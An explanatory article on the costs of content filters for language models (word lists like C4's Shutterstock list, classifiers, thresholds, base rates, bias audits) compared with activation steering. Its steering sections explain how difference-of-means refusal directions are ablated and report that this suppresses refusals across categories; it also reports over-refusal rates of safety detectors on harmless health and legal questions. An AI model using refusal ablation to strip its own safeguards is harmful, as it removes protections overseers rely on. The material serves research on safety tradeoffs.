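# What content filters cost language models, and whether steering activations costs less

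## How filters and activation controls work, and how their costs are counted

A content filter for a language model removes or blocks text that the model's developer does not want it to learn from, receive or produce. Examples include the word list used to filter C4, a large dataset of web text, and the classifiers that Anthropic announced for its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These filters look for particular words or a statistical resemblance to known bad examples, so they also catch acceptable text that looks similar. As a result, the model may lack some knowledge or may refuse someone who had a good reason to ask. Activation steering is a newer technique that leaves the text alone and changes the numbers a model computes while processing it. Steering also has side effects, and whether it does less harm than filtering depends on how the harm is measured.

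A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. Most of its knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict general text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and every layer computes a vector for it, typically a list of several thousand numbers. These vectors are the model's activations.

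The operator of a model is whoever runs it. An operator that also trains the model can delete text from the training data so that the model never learns unwanted knowledge or habits. Once the model is in service, the operator can screen prompts and replies and block those that fail. It can also alter the model's activations partway through the computation.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that measures applied after pretraining leave the unwanted capability inside the model, where a cleverly worded prompt or further fine-tuning can bring it out again. Deleting the relevant text from the training data avoids that problem, but reversing the deletion requires retraining the model, at least partly, whereas a developer can easily loosen a prompt filter the same day.

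### Blocklists, classifiers and thresholds

A blocklist is a list of words or patterns that mark a text for removal. It needs only a string search, which takes so little compute that it can be run over hundreds of millions of documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a blocklist of 6,178 terms to find documents related to biological threats, and treated a document as suspect if it contained two or more of them. The terms include the names of dangerous virus families, but also "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly".

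On a labelled test set, this list flagged 98% of the unwanted documents (its recall), and 58% of the documents it flagged were in fact unwanted (its precision). When ordinary web documents were added to the test set, the same list still had 98% recall, but its precision fell to 44%.

A content classifier is a trained model that scores each text for unwanted content, and the operator removes texts that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more texts, which raises recall but usually reduces precision, because the additional texts have lower scores and are less likely to be unwanted. O'Brien and colleagues set their threshold at only 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1 because they would rather lose some acceptable documents than keep unwanted ones.

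Prompt filters can be adjusted in the same way. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a prompt filter at a range of thresholds. Stricter settings let the model answer fewer harmful prompts but made the system refuse more legitimate ones. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) found the same pattern in a detector for requests that combine images and text, and chose a threshold of 0.4 to keep false refusals low. An operator can change such a threshold without retraining the detector or the model.

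No choice of threshold is neutral. A common default is the threshold with the best F1 score, 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R, which penalises a filter that does badly on either. Rathi and Radford used it for their main experiments. But F1 weights precision and recall equally, and neither an operator guarding against a weapon recipe nor one running a homework helper has a reason to do that. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* adds that the threshold with the best F1 on prompts is not necessarily the best for the whole system, since the model behind the filter also refuses some prompts.

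### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose that 1,000 of a million prompts are harmful. A filter with 95% recall flags 950 of them. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable prompts. It therefore blocks 10,940 prompts in total, and its precision, the share of blocked prompts that are harmful, is 950/10,940, or about 9%.

The cause is the base rate, the share of unwanted texts among everything the filter sees. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b,

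precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

The table holds the filter fixed at 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate and changes only the base rate.

| Harmful prompts per million | Harmful prompts flagged | Acceptable prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 1% |

People ignore base rates in other fields too. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) gives the textbook example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being ill. Researchers have documented that medical students and staff tend to ignore the base rate.

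Published figures for safety filters can be misread in the same way, because test sets contain far more harmful text than real traffic does. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) tested small classifiers on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones. One, based on the compact language model DistilBERT, had a precision of 98.6%, although it flagged about 10% of the harmless prompts and missed 23% of the harmful ones. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, the formula would give this classifier a precision below 1%. Some popular summaries cannot show this drop. The ROC curve, for example, plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes from earlier work that such summaries do not depend on the base rate, while precision does. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*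 (2026), which concerns detectors for fraudulent calls and similar deception, recommends stating precision over a range of plausible base rates, since nobody knows the true one exactly.

Operators with real traffic can fix the share of ordinary conversations that the filter may flag and accept whatever recall results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calibrated several of Anthropic's classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and its final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Measuring this rate requires no labels, and it limits the number of false positives to at most 500 in a million exchanges. It does not give the precision, because anywhere from nearly none to all of those 500 flagged exchanges could be harmful.

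### Whole documents or single tokens

A filter also has a grain, the unit of text that it removes. If a classifier flags 20 tokens in a 1,000-token training document and the developer removes the whole document, 980 acceptable tokens are lost too. The token-level precision of that removal is 2%, even if the classifier made no errors. Raising the threshold enough to keep the 980 tokens would also keep the 20 flagged ones.

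Small fragments of text matter to developers because models learn from them. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French, although OpenAI trained it on English documents with only occasional scraps of French. They therefore filter single tokens, in one of two ways. Loss masking keeps the flagged tokens as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also skips training on these tokens, and it replaces each one with a blank marker so that the model never sees it, which leaves gaps in the surrounding sentence.

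Filtering individual tokens rather than whole documents requires token-level labels, which are harder to get. Whether "virus" is a medical or a computer security term depends on the words on both sides of it. In "insert the catheter", the developer may want to remove all three words, though only "catheter" is medical on its own. Token filtering thus avoids discarding the harmless rest of a document, but it requires a harder classification task that introduces its own errors.

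### Adding a direction and removing one

Steering rests on the observation that some properties of a text correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of activations. To find such a direction, researchers collect one set of texts that have a property and another set that lack it, run both through the model, and record the activations at a chosen layer. They average each set and subtract:

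v = (mean activation with the property) − (mean activation without it).

The sets can be prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered, as in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), or replies that the model wrote under opposite instructions about its character, as in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026). Two prompts may be enough. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and used the result to make a model's output more pleasant. Averaging over many texts tends to cancel accidental differences, but not systematic ones. If all the rude examples come from forums and all the polite ones from encyclopedias, v will also contain some of the difference between the two sources.

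To steer, the operator adds a multiple of this vector to the activation h while the model runs:

h' = h + αv.

The strength α is adjustable. A positive value pushes the output towards the property, and a negative value pushes it away. *PERSONA* (2026) steered a model along a direction for inventiveness and had another model rate the replies from 0 to 100. The ratings were 42 at α = −1, 63 with no steering, 88 at α = 1 and 96 at α = 2.

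Directional ablation removes a property instead of adding more or less of it. The operator first scales v to length 1, which gives d, and then subtracts the part of the activation that lies along d:

h' = h − (h·d)d.

The dot product h·d measures how far h extends in the direction of d. Removing h's component along d makes this value zero, whatever it was before, so there is no strength to tune.

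Suppose activations have two dimensions, with a mean of (3, 1) for refused prompts and (1, 1) for answered prompts. The difference between the means is v = (2, 0), and the unit vector in that direction is d = (1, 0). If a new prompt has activation (1, 2), adding v once changes it to (3, 2), which matches the refused prompts' mean on the first axis. Ablating d instead changes it to (0, 2). But answered prompts average 1 on that axis, not 0, so ablation may produce an activation that ordinary text never does. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a weakness of ablation and reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense under it.

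Ablation can also damage other concepts, and the damage grows with their overlap with d. In the same example, an unrelated concept at (0, 1) has a dot product of zero with d, so ablation leaves it unchanged. A concept at (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with d. Ablation removes the 0.6 and leaves (0, 0.8), so the concept keeps 80% of its length. Its direction also changes, so only 64% remains along the original direction. In general, a unit vector with cosine c to d keeps √(1 − c²) of its length, which is 95% for a cosine of 0.3 and 44% for a cosine of 0.9.

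Addition spills over differently because it moves every activation by the same αv, including those of texts unrelated to the property. In the example, adding v once raises the reading along the overlapping concept by 1.2, whether or not the text concerns that concept, and leaves the reading along (0, 1) unchanged.

This kind of overlap occurs in real models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted separate directions for different kinds of refusal and found that they were geometrically distinct but shared a large component. Ablating a direction built from a mixture of these kinds suppressed refusal across categories and models. An operator who tries to stop a model from refusing harmless medical questions may therefore also weaken its refusals of other requests.

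Conditional steering is meant to limit the damage by steering only when a test on the activations indicates a need. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a small classifier at each layer to tell activations of unwanted text from those of neutral text. Its output g, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture (1 − g)h + gT(h), where h is the original activation and T(h) is the steered one. The activations of neutral tokens barely change. Because the method uses a classifier, false positives and base rates matter here as they do for filters, but a false positive needlessly steers one token's activation instead of blocking a reply.

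### Who can steer

Changing an activation requires the ability to interrupt the model between layers. The developer has this access, as does anyone who hosts an open-weight model, one whose parameters are available to download. A business that rents a model through an API, an interface that accepts prompts and returns replies, usually lacks it. Turner and colleagues list this among the limits of their method. Such a business can still put its own blocklist or classifier in front of the model.

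O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer who keeps a model's weights private can monitor and filter everything that passes through it, whereas anyone downstream can modify an open model as they please. A host can therefore add steering to an open model, or leave out run-time steering that the developer recommended. This is a large part of the case for filtering the training data of open models, because that safeguard is built into the weights.

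Developers both read and change activations, and reading them is the milder operation. The classifiers of Cunningham and colleagues include linear probes, simple formulas that score a conversation from activations the model has already computed. Such a probe is a content classifier with access to more information than the text alone, and it blocks or passes a reply without steering it.

### What counts as a cost

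The broadest measure is a general benchmark, usually MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. A lower score after filtering or steering indicates broad damage, but an unchanged score is weak evidence that the model is undamaged, since a filter may wipe out a narrow subject that contributes few questions. Scores also need a baseline. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a fall from 33.7% to 30.8% on a test of hazardous knowledge as a 33% reduction. Random guessing on four-option questions earns 25%, so the model's margin over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The same change is a drop of 2.9 points in the raw score, which sounds much smaller.

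Researchers also measure the effect on subjects close to the filtered one, which are the most likely to suffer. They call what the filter is meant to remove from the model the forget domain, and what it should leave intact the retain domain. Rathi and Radford filtered out medical text and measured the effect on biology. Chen and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and found that over-aggressive filtering harmed the model mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology. Researchers often measure loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of, say, a biology paper. Loss shows small changes that a multiple-choice test would miss.

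The standard worry about steering is that it makes text less fluent, which researchers usually measure by perplexity. A perplexity of 16 means that the model predicting the text is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. When Turner and colleagues used their "Love" minus "Hate" vector to make a Llama model less toxic, its average toxicity score on a standard set of prompts fell from 0.127 to 0.101, while the perplexity of its output rose from 16.0 to 20.4. They also found that steering had a negligible effect on factual questions unrelated to the vector, so the factual test alone would not have revealed the loss of fluency.

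All such comparisons depend on how strongly the model is steered. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues measured perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences and scores on MMLU, and found that stronger steering generally lowered toxicity but worsened both measures. They therefore compare methods over a range of strengths. A single hand-picked strength can make almost any method look good, and so can a hand-picked threshold for a filter.

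The drawback that users notice is over-refusal, which means declining a request that should have been answered. Researchers test for it with harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and the results vary considerably by subject and model. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tested a detector on 1,000 harmless health questions and 1,063 harmless legal ones. Paired with Mistral-7B-Instruct, the detector flagged 12.8% of the health questions and 6.3% of the legal ones. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it flagged 3.9% and 0.9%. These figures leave out questions that the model itself would have refused, so users of the combined system could see more refusals than the figures suggest.

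## The word list behind the C4 dataset

In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, to train a language model called T5. They started from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages, most of which is menus, error messages and other boilerplate. They cleaned it with simple rules, such as discarding pages that had fewer than five sentences or contained a curly bracket, which usually indicates computer code. They also discarded every page that contained any word on a public list of obscene terms, because they thought offensive language, like source code, was unlikely to help with the tasks they were studying.

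Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published versions of C4 with and without this last rule. The corpus has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens without the rule, and 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens with it. The list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens.

Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, wrote the list to filter its search suggestions and recommendations. The open-source index Ecosyste.ms dates the public copy to March 2012. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) gives the test for including a word as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" and describes the answer as subjective. The company invites anyone to add words, and the project has grown to more than 25 languages, including Klingon.

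This is a sensible test for search suggestions, because a mistake does little harm. If the list wrongly includes a medical word, the search box doesn't suggest it and the user has to type it in full. In C4, the same mistake removes the whole page. The English list includes "sex", so the filter removes pages about sex education and sex discrimination along with pornography. T5 also learned its vocabulary from the filtered text, so it has no token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex".

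The rule is also more likely to remove long pages. If each word of ordinary text independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being on the list, a page of n words would survive with probability 0.9999ⁿ. A 400-word page would have a 4% chance of removal, a 1,400-word page 13%, and a 10,000-word page 63%. These figures are only illustrative, because words in real text cluster by topic. The corpus sizes are consistent with this pattern, since removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and surviving ones about 430, but the difference may also be because pornographic pages are long.

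Raffel and colleagues deleted only the lines that contained the word "Javascript", which appears in many browser warnings. If they had done the same for obscene words, they would have kept the rest of a medical article that contained one, but also much of a pornographic page.

### What the removed pages were about

Dodge and colleagues drew 100,000 of the removed documents at random and weighted the words in each, giving more weight to words that were frequent in that document and rare in the others. A clustering algorithm then sorted the documents into 50 groups with similar vocabulary. Only 16 of these groups, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Documents in other groups were about medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

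The 31% is a rough estimate of how much of the removed text was sexual. The remaining 69% can't all be counted as false positives, because some clusters consisted of hate speech, which the list's users presumably wanted to remove. A largely sexual cluster may also contain some acceptable health advice, since the clusters group documents by topic and nobody labelled the 100,000 documents one by one. The list's precision for offensive text in general is therefore unknown.

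The auditors then searched for 22 patterns that mention a gender, sexual orientation, race or religion, and measured how strongly each went together with removal. Their measure was pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [ P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal)) ].

The score is zero if pages that mention a term are removed no more often than other pages, and positive if they are removed more often. Words for sexual orientation scored highest, well ahead of racial and ethnic terms. They included "heterosexual", which suggests that much of the effect comes from any discussion of sexuality.

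Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 removed documents for "lesbian" and "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones to be inoffensive or non-sexual, and several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating. With so few documents, either share could easily be off by ten points. In this sample, the list mostly removed sexual or offensive pages, but it also removed a large minority of acceptable ones.

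The differences between dialects were larger. The auditors estimated them by assigning each document to its most probable dialect, using a model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and on US census data.

| Most probable dialect | Share of documents that the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

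These figures include every removal, justified or not, and a model trained on tweets may misclassify web pages. It might label sexually explicit slang as African American English regardless of its source. The list also only partly explains why C4 contains so little of this dialect. African American English makes up 0.07% of C4's documents, or about 256,000. If the list removed 42% of the original number, it removed roughly 185,000 documents. Keeping them all would have raised the share to only about 0.11%. An operator who wants a model to handle the dialect well would have to collect more text in it as well as drop the list.

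### What the models lost

Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on such data to do badly on text by and about minorities, but they did not train any to test this. Three other papers from 2021 measured effects on models, though none isolated the effect of the Shutterstock list.

*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021) provides the nearest test of a word list, using a blocklist different from C4's. It compares two small models of 128 million parameters, one trained on a web corpus and the other on the same corpus after the blocklist had removed documents. The blocklist lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 49.0% to 46.2%. It raised perplexity on a second benchmark, lm1b, by 10%, from 73.1 to 80.4.

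Part of the explanation could be that the benchmarks contain offensive text, since 2.3% of the lm1b test examples include a listed word. But when Ngo and colleagues removed such examples, the filtered model's perplexity was still 10% higher than the unfiltered model's (94.3 against 85.7), so the blocklist had evidently made the model worse at ordinary text as well. The comparison may understate how much word lists harm a model, because the "unfiltered" corpus included C4, which had presumably already been filtered with Shutterstock's list.

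The researchers propose filtering with a language model instead of a word list. They write short "trigger phrases" that typify the rhetoric they want to remove, such as a racist slogan. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters then computes how likely each phrase is to follow the beginning of each document. If a phrase is a likely continuation, the document probably expresses similar views, and the researchers remove it. In principle, this catches racist text that contains no slur.

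Eleven of the authors' colleagues at Cohere checked the results by hand. They labelled 9.4% of the documents flagged for removal as harmful, compared with 0.7% of those not flagged. But they labelled 83% of the flagged documents harmless, and another 5.9% explained racism and similar topics or argued against them. Harmful text was about fourteen times as common among the flagged documents, but the method's precision was only 9% because harmful documents are rare. For training, Ngo and colleagues applied the method after a blocklist, with a threshold that removed 3.7% of the corpus. Models trained with both filters did better on both benchmarks than models trained with the blocklist alone, but worse than models trained with neither. The models trained with both filters also produced less toxic text.

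In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 and on three versions of it with further filtering. They scored documents with the Perspective API, a classifier that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw trained to detect rude or disrespectful comments, and removed documents that scored above a threshold. Their experiment therefore shows the effect of adding a classifier to the word list. In the table, a lower loss is better.

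| Highest toxicity score kept | Share of C4 documents kept | Loss on least toxic pages | Loss on most toxic pages | Loss on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further filter | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |

The strictest filter raised the loss by 7% on the least toxic pages and by 34% on the most toxic. Higher loss on toxic pages is partly intended, since a model that predicts abuse badly is less likely to write it. In 25 attempts at each harmless prompt, the model trained on plain C4 produced at least one toxic continuation for 44% of the prompts, compared with 17% for the model trained with the strictest filter. But the strictest filter also made the model predict ordinary text about as badly as a model a third of its size. The mildest filter looks like a much better tradeoff,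 since it lowered the 44% to 28% and barely changed the loss on the least toxic pages.

The extra filtering raised the model's loss more on text by or about some groups than others. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for actresses. Among ethnic groups, the increase was largest for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. The original model's loss was already higher on tweets in African American English (5.53) than on White-aligned tweets (4.77), and filtering widened that gap too.

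Welbl and colleagues show that a filter on a model's output can be biased even if it changes the loss only slightly. If a filter lets every text through with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss per token on a document of n tokens by at most −(ln ε)/n. If a filter blocked three-quarters of all texts about actresses, so that ε is 0.25, the loss per token on a 100-token text would rise by at most (ln 4)/100, or about 0.014.

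*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) tested four methods that modify GPT-2's output after pretraining, without changing the original training data. One of them, PPLM, is an early relative of activation steering. As the model writes, PPLM repeatedly adjusts its activations in the direction that a toxicity classifier scores as less toxic. Another, GeDi, combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model. The third method fine-tunes the model on harmless text, and the fourth generates ten replies and returns the least toxic.

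The researchers tested the modified models on harmless tweets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mention a minority identity, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by about 0.74 and 1.46 respectively. The researchers attribute some of the damage to the difference between tweets and the online comments they used to train the methods, but that would not by itself explain why the loss rose twice as much on tweets that mention a minority identity.

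The researchers compared dialects using tweets in African American English and their equivalents in White-aligned English. Unmodified GPT-2 already had about three times the perplexity on the African American English versions, and the ratio rose to nearly 400 as the researchers strengthened GeDi. At GeDi's default strength the perplexity was close to infinite, so the trend matters more than the exact figure. Crowdworkers also compared the modified models' continuations with those of unmodified GPT-2. They rated the modified models lower on topicality, fluency and style when the prompts were in African American English than when they were in White-aligned English.

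Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all four methods rely on. Annotators who don't know African American English tend to mistake it for abuse, and abusive comments often name the groups they attack. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat the dialect and the names as signs of toxicity. Steering activations does not help if the same classifier is used to choose the steering direction. Whether to train a model on toxic text at all is a separate question, which depends on how useful that text is in training.

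### Filters and guardrails in 2026

In June 2026, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues compared the Shutterstock list with newer tools in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They extracted sentences from 102,727 English documents in a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot and looked for mentions of gender and regional origin. They ran the sentences through four filters for training data and three guardrails, which are classifiers that screen a model's prompts and replies once it is in use. The filters were the Shutterstock list; Hatebase, a list of slurs; and two trained classifiers, HateBERT and the one used for the Dolma training corpus. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the research model MD-Judge.

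These tools often disagree. Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard reached 0.60 with each other, but Meta's Llama Guard reached only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. The Shutterstock list scored 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, so a string search from 2012 agreed with each of them more than Llama Guard did. Stranisci and colleagues interpret this as a sign that guardrails rely on the same words as the blocklist. The guardrails may instead be recognising sexual text correctly, and kappa values alone can't show which explanation is right.

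Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of harm. The guardrails classified between 1.5% and 4.2% of 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged as unsafe. Two-thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe labels were for intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters targets. But MD-Judge also labeled 2,948 sentences as containing toxicity or harmful portrayals of groups, a category that Hatebase, HateBERT and the Dolma classifier are meant to cover.

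Stranisci and colleagues report that the systems flag mentions of marginalised groups too often. The Shutterstock list flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people, compared with 49% for cisgender people, and 61% of sentences mentioning women, compared with 47% for men. It flagged 99% of sentences mentioning Central Americans. The guardrails showed similar gaps. Qwen3Guard, for example, flagged 68% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 44% of those mentioning cisgender people.

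These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. If the Shutterstock list flagged one in 100 sentences about some group and the other filters flagged none, its rate for that group would be 100%. A high percentage may therefore mean that this list, rather than the other filters, did most of the flagging. The audit gives good reason to suspect unequal treatment, but it does not measure how much more likely an ordinary sentence about a transgender person is to be removed.

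For the human comparison, two linguistics students each judged the same 500 sentences. They decided whether to remove each sentence, rather than rating its toxicity, and could describe the harm that keeping or removing it might cause. They agreed on 85% of the decisions (a kappa of 0.46). They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged.

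That is far more than the share of acceptable pages that Dodge and colleagues found in their "lesbian" and "gay" samples. The students judged single sentences, which are often harmless even on an objectionable page, and they could keep an unpleasant sentence if removing it would do more harm. The researchers had also chosen many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so the percentages probably exceed the error rates on ordinary web text. Two annotators from one university course also cannot represent the people the filters affect.

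The students' reasons are more informative than the percentages. The researchers sorted them into categories and paired those that concerned the same subject.

| Subject | Harm of keeping the text | Sentences | Harm of removing the text | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats sex workers as commodities | 41 | Makes sex workers less visible | 22 |
| Race | Objectifies people by race | 32 | Loses representation of a group | 37 |
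| Politics | Spreads a slanted account | 17 | Loses a political viewpoint | 54 |
| Risky behaviour | Invites people to take risks | 35 | Loses practical information | 76 |
| Hate | Spreads hate speech | 14 | Loses first-person testimony | 16 |

The Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about scraping rough skin to examine a wart, but an annotator wanted to keep it as practical information for people with the condition. Advertisements for sex work were harder to judge. The annotators wanted to remove a sentence promoting webcam performers because it objectified the performers, but they wanted to keep an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because some sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. No classifier threshold would settle such a case, because the disagreement is about what the training data is for.

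### Why developers still use word lists

Word lists are attractive mainly because they need little computation. In the blog post *Negative words can be harmful*, Zhou urges readers to abandon the Shutterstock list as outdated but grants that word lists are convenient and scale easily to trillions of tokens. The likelihood method of Ngo and colleagues requires running a language model on the opening of every document. They tried models of 128 and 355 million parameters to save computation, but these did not reliably find the unwanted text.

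C4's filtering rules are crude, but Welbl and colleagues estimated that 0.6% of its documents are toxic, compared with 4.3% in GPT-2's training data. Without a prompt, their model trained on C4 also wrote toxic text less often than GPT-2 did. C4's other cleaning rules and its different sources may account for much of these differences, so the comparison does not show how much the word list contributed.

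A word list is also easy to inspect. Anyone can read it and find the word that caused a page to be deleted, and Dodge and colleagues could measure its effect by switching off a single rule. With a trained classifier, an auditor has to infer the bias from thousands of scores, and correcting it usually means collecting new labels and retraining. Ngo and colleagues fixed their blocklist just by removing words such as "asian" and "canadian" from the public list they started with before filtering.

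## Keeping toxic text and steering it away afterwards

Removing toxic text from the training data also removes the examples from which a model learns to recognise toxicity. A model that moderates comments needs that ability. Steering a model away from toxicity may also depend on it, because steering works cleanly only if the activations contain a direction for toxicity that overlaps little with other features.

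In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured how much filtering reduces a model's ability to recognize toxic text. They started from C4 without the Shutterstock list applied and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. For most versions, they removed documents that scored above a threshold on the Perspective API, the toxicity classifier that Welbl and colleagues also used. For one version they applied the Shutterstock list instead, and for another an "inverse" filter, which removes the least toxic documents.

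To test recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of offensive text and scored it on four test sets. To test toxic output, they gave the models prompts that tend to draw out abuse and rated the continuations with the Perspective API. They also tested ordinary question answering. The last three columns of the table show the percentage change from the model trained on all the data.

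| Documents removed | Share of data kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (score below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Any word on the Shutterstock list | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | – |

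The strictest filter halved toxic output, but it also reduced the model's recognition of toxic text by 5%, and fine-tuning on labelled examples did not make up for the loss. Most of the loss came from DynaHate, a set of examples that people wrote to fool classifiers. The score on DynaHate's last round dropped from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on an easier test set dropped from 91.2 to 89.4.

These results include a direct test of the Shutterstock list, which the 2021 papers lacked. The list removed 21% of the data and cut toxic output by 26%. The Perspective filter, with a threshold of 0.7, cut toxic output by nearly as much while removing only 14% of the data. The classifier therefore looks less wasteful than the word list, although Perspective was also used to judge the output.

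Because training is expensive, Longpre and colleagues trained only one model per filter, so differences of a percent or two could be chance. They also note that the filtered models may answer questions worse simply because they had less data. But the inverse filter removed 8% of the data and question answering improved slightly, which counts against this explanation. They recommend that developers prioritize recognizing toxic text during pretraining, because other methods can curb toxic output later.

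### Why more toxic text might help steering

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that training on toxic text makes toxicity easier to remove afterwards. A model represents far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts must overlap. If toxic text is rare, toxicity may share a direction with unrelated, more common concepts, and steering along that direction disturbs them too. More toxic text should separate toxicity from the other concepts, which would make steering less damaging.

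Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ·vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. Entanglement is 0 for a direction at right angles to all the others, and 1 for a direction that coincides with another or points exactly opposite to it. If N concepts share M dimensions and N is larger than M, the most entangled concept must score at least √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)).

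Li and colleagues first tested the idea on a tiny model with four-dimensional activations. The training data came from three artificial generators, each producing four different sequences of symbols, so the model had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. The formula gives a minimum entanglement of 0.43 for this case. They varied the amount of data from one generator and trained ten models for each amount. When data from that generator was scarce, its patterns were more entangled than the rest. With more data, their entanglement fell sharply towards the level of the others, about 0.8.

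So frequency matters in this model, but even common patterns stay far from the theoretical minimum. Ablating a direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with another concept's vector shortens that vector to 60% of its length.

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, on C4 plus posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models for each share. They kept the amount of clean text from C4 constant, so the total training data grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

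The experiment tests whether concentrated toxic text helps later steering. It cannot show what C4 would gain from dropping the Shutterstock list, because adding 4chan posts does not restore the acceptable pages that the list removed.

Li and colleagues then looked for the cleaner direction in the activations. Olmo-1B has 24 layers, each with 16 attention heads, components that draw information from earlier tokens into the current one. For each of the 384 heads, the researchers trained a linear probe to separate toxic from harmless texts in ToxiGen, a human-labeled dataset of machine-generated statements about 13 demographic groups. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained without any (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). More heads also reached unusually high accuracy, which matters because the steering method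 uses only the most accurate heads.

Probe accuracy is related to entanglement but does not measure it. A direction may separate toxic from harmless statements very well and still overlap with the direction for another concept, such as religion. Li and colleagues did not calculate the entanglement of toxicity in Olmo-1B, but they listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to its toxicity direction. They counted about 11 toxic tokens in the model trained with 4chan text and 6 in the model trained without it. The evidence that the tiny model's result applies to the language model is therefore indirect.

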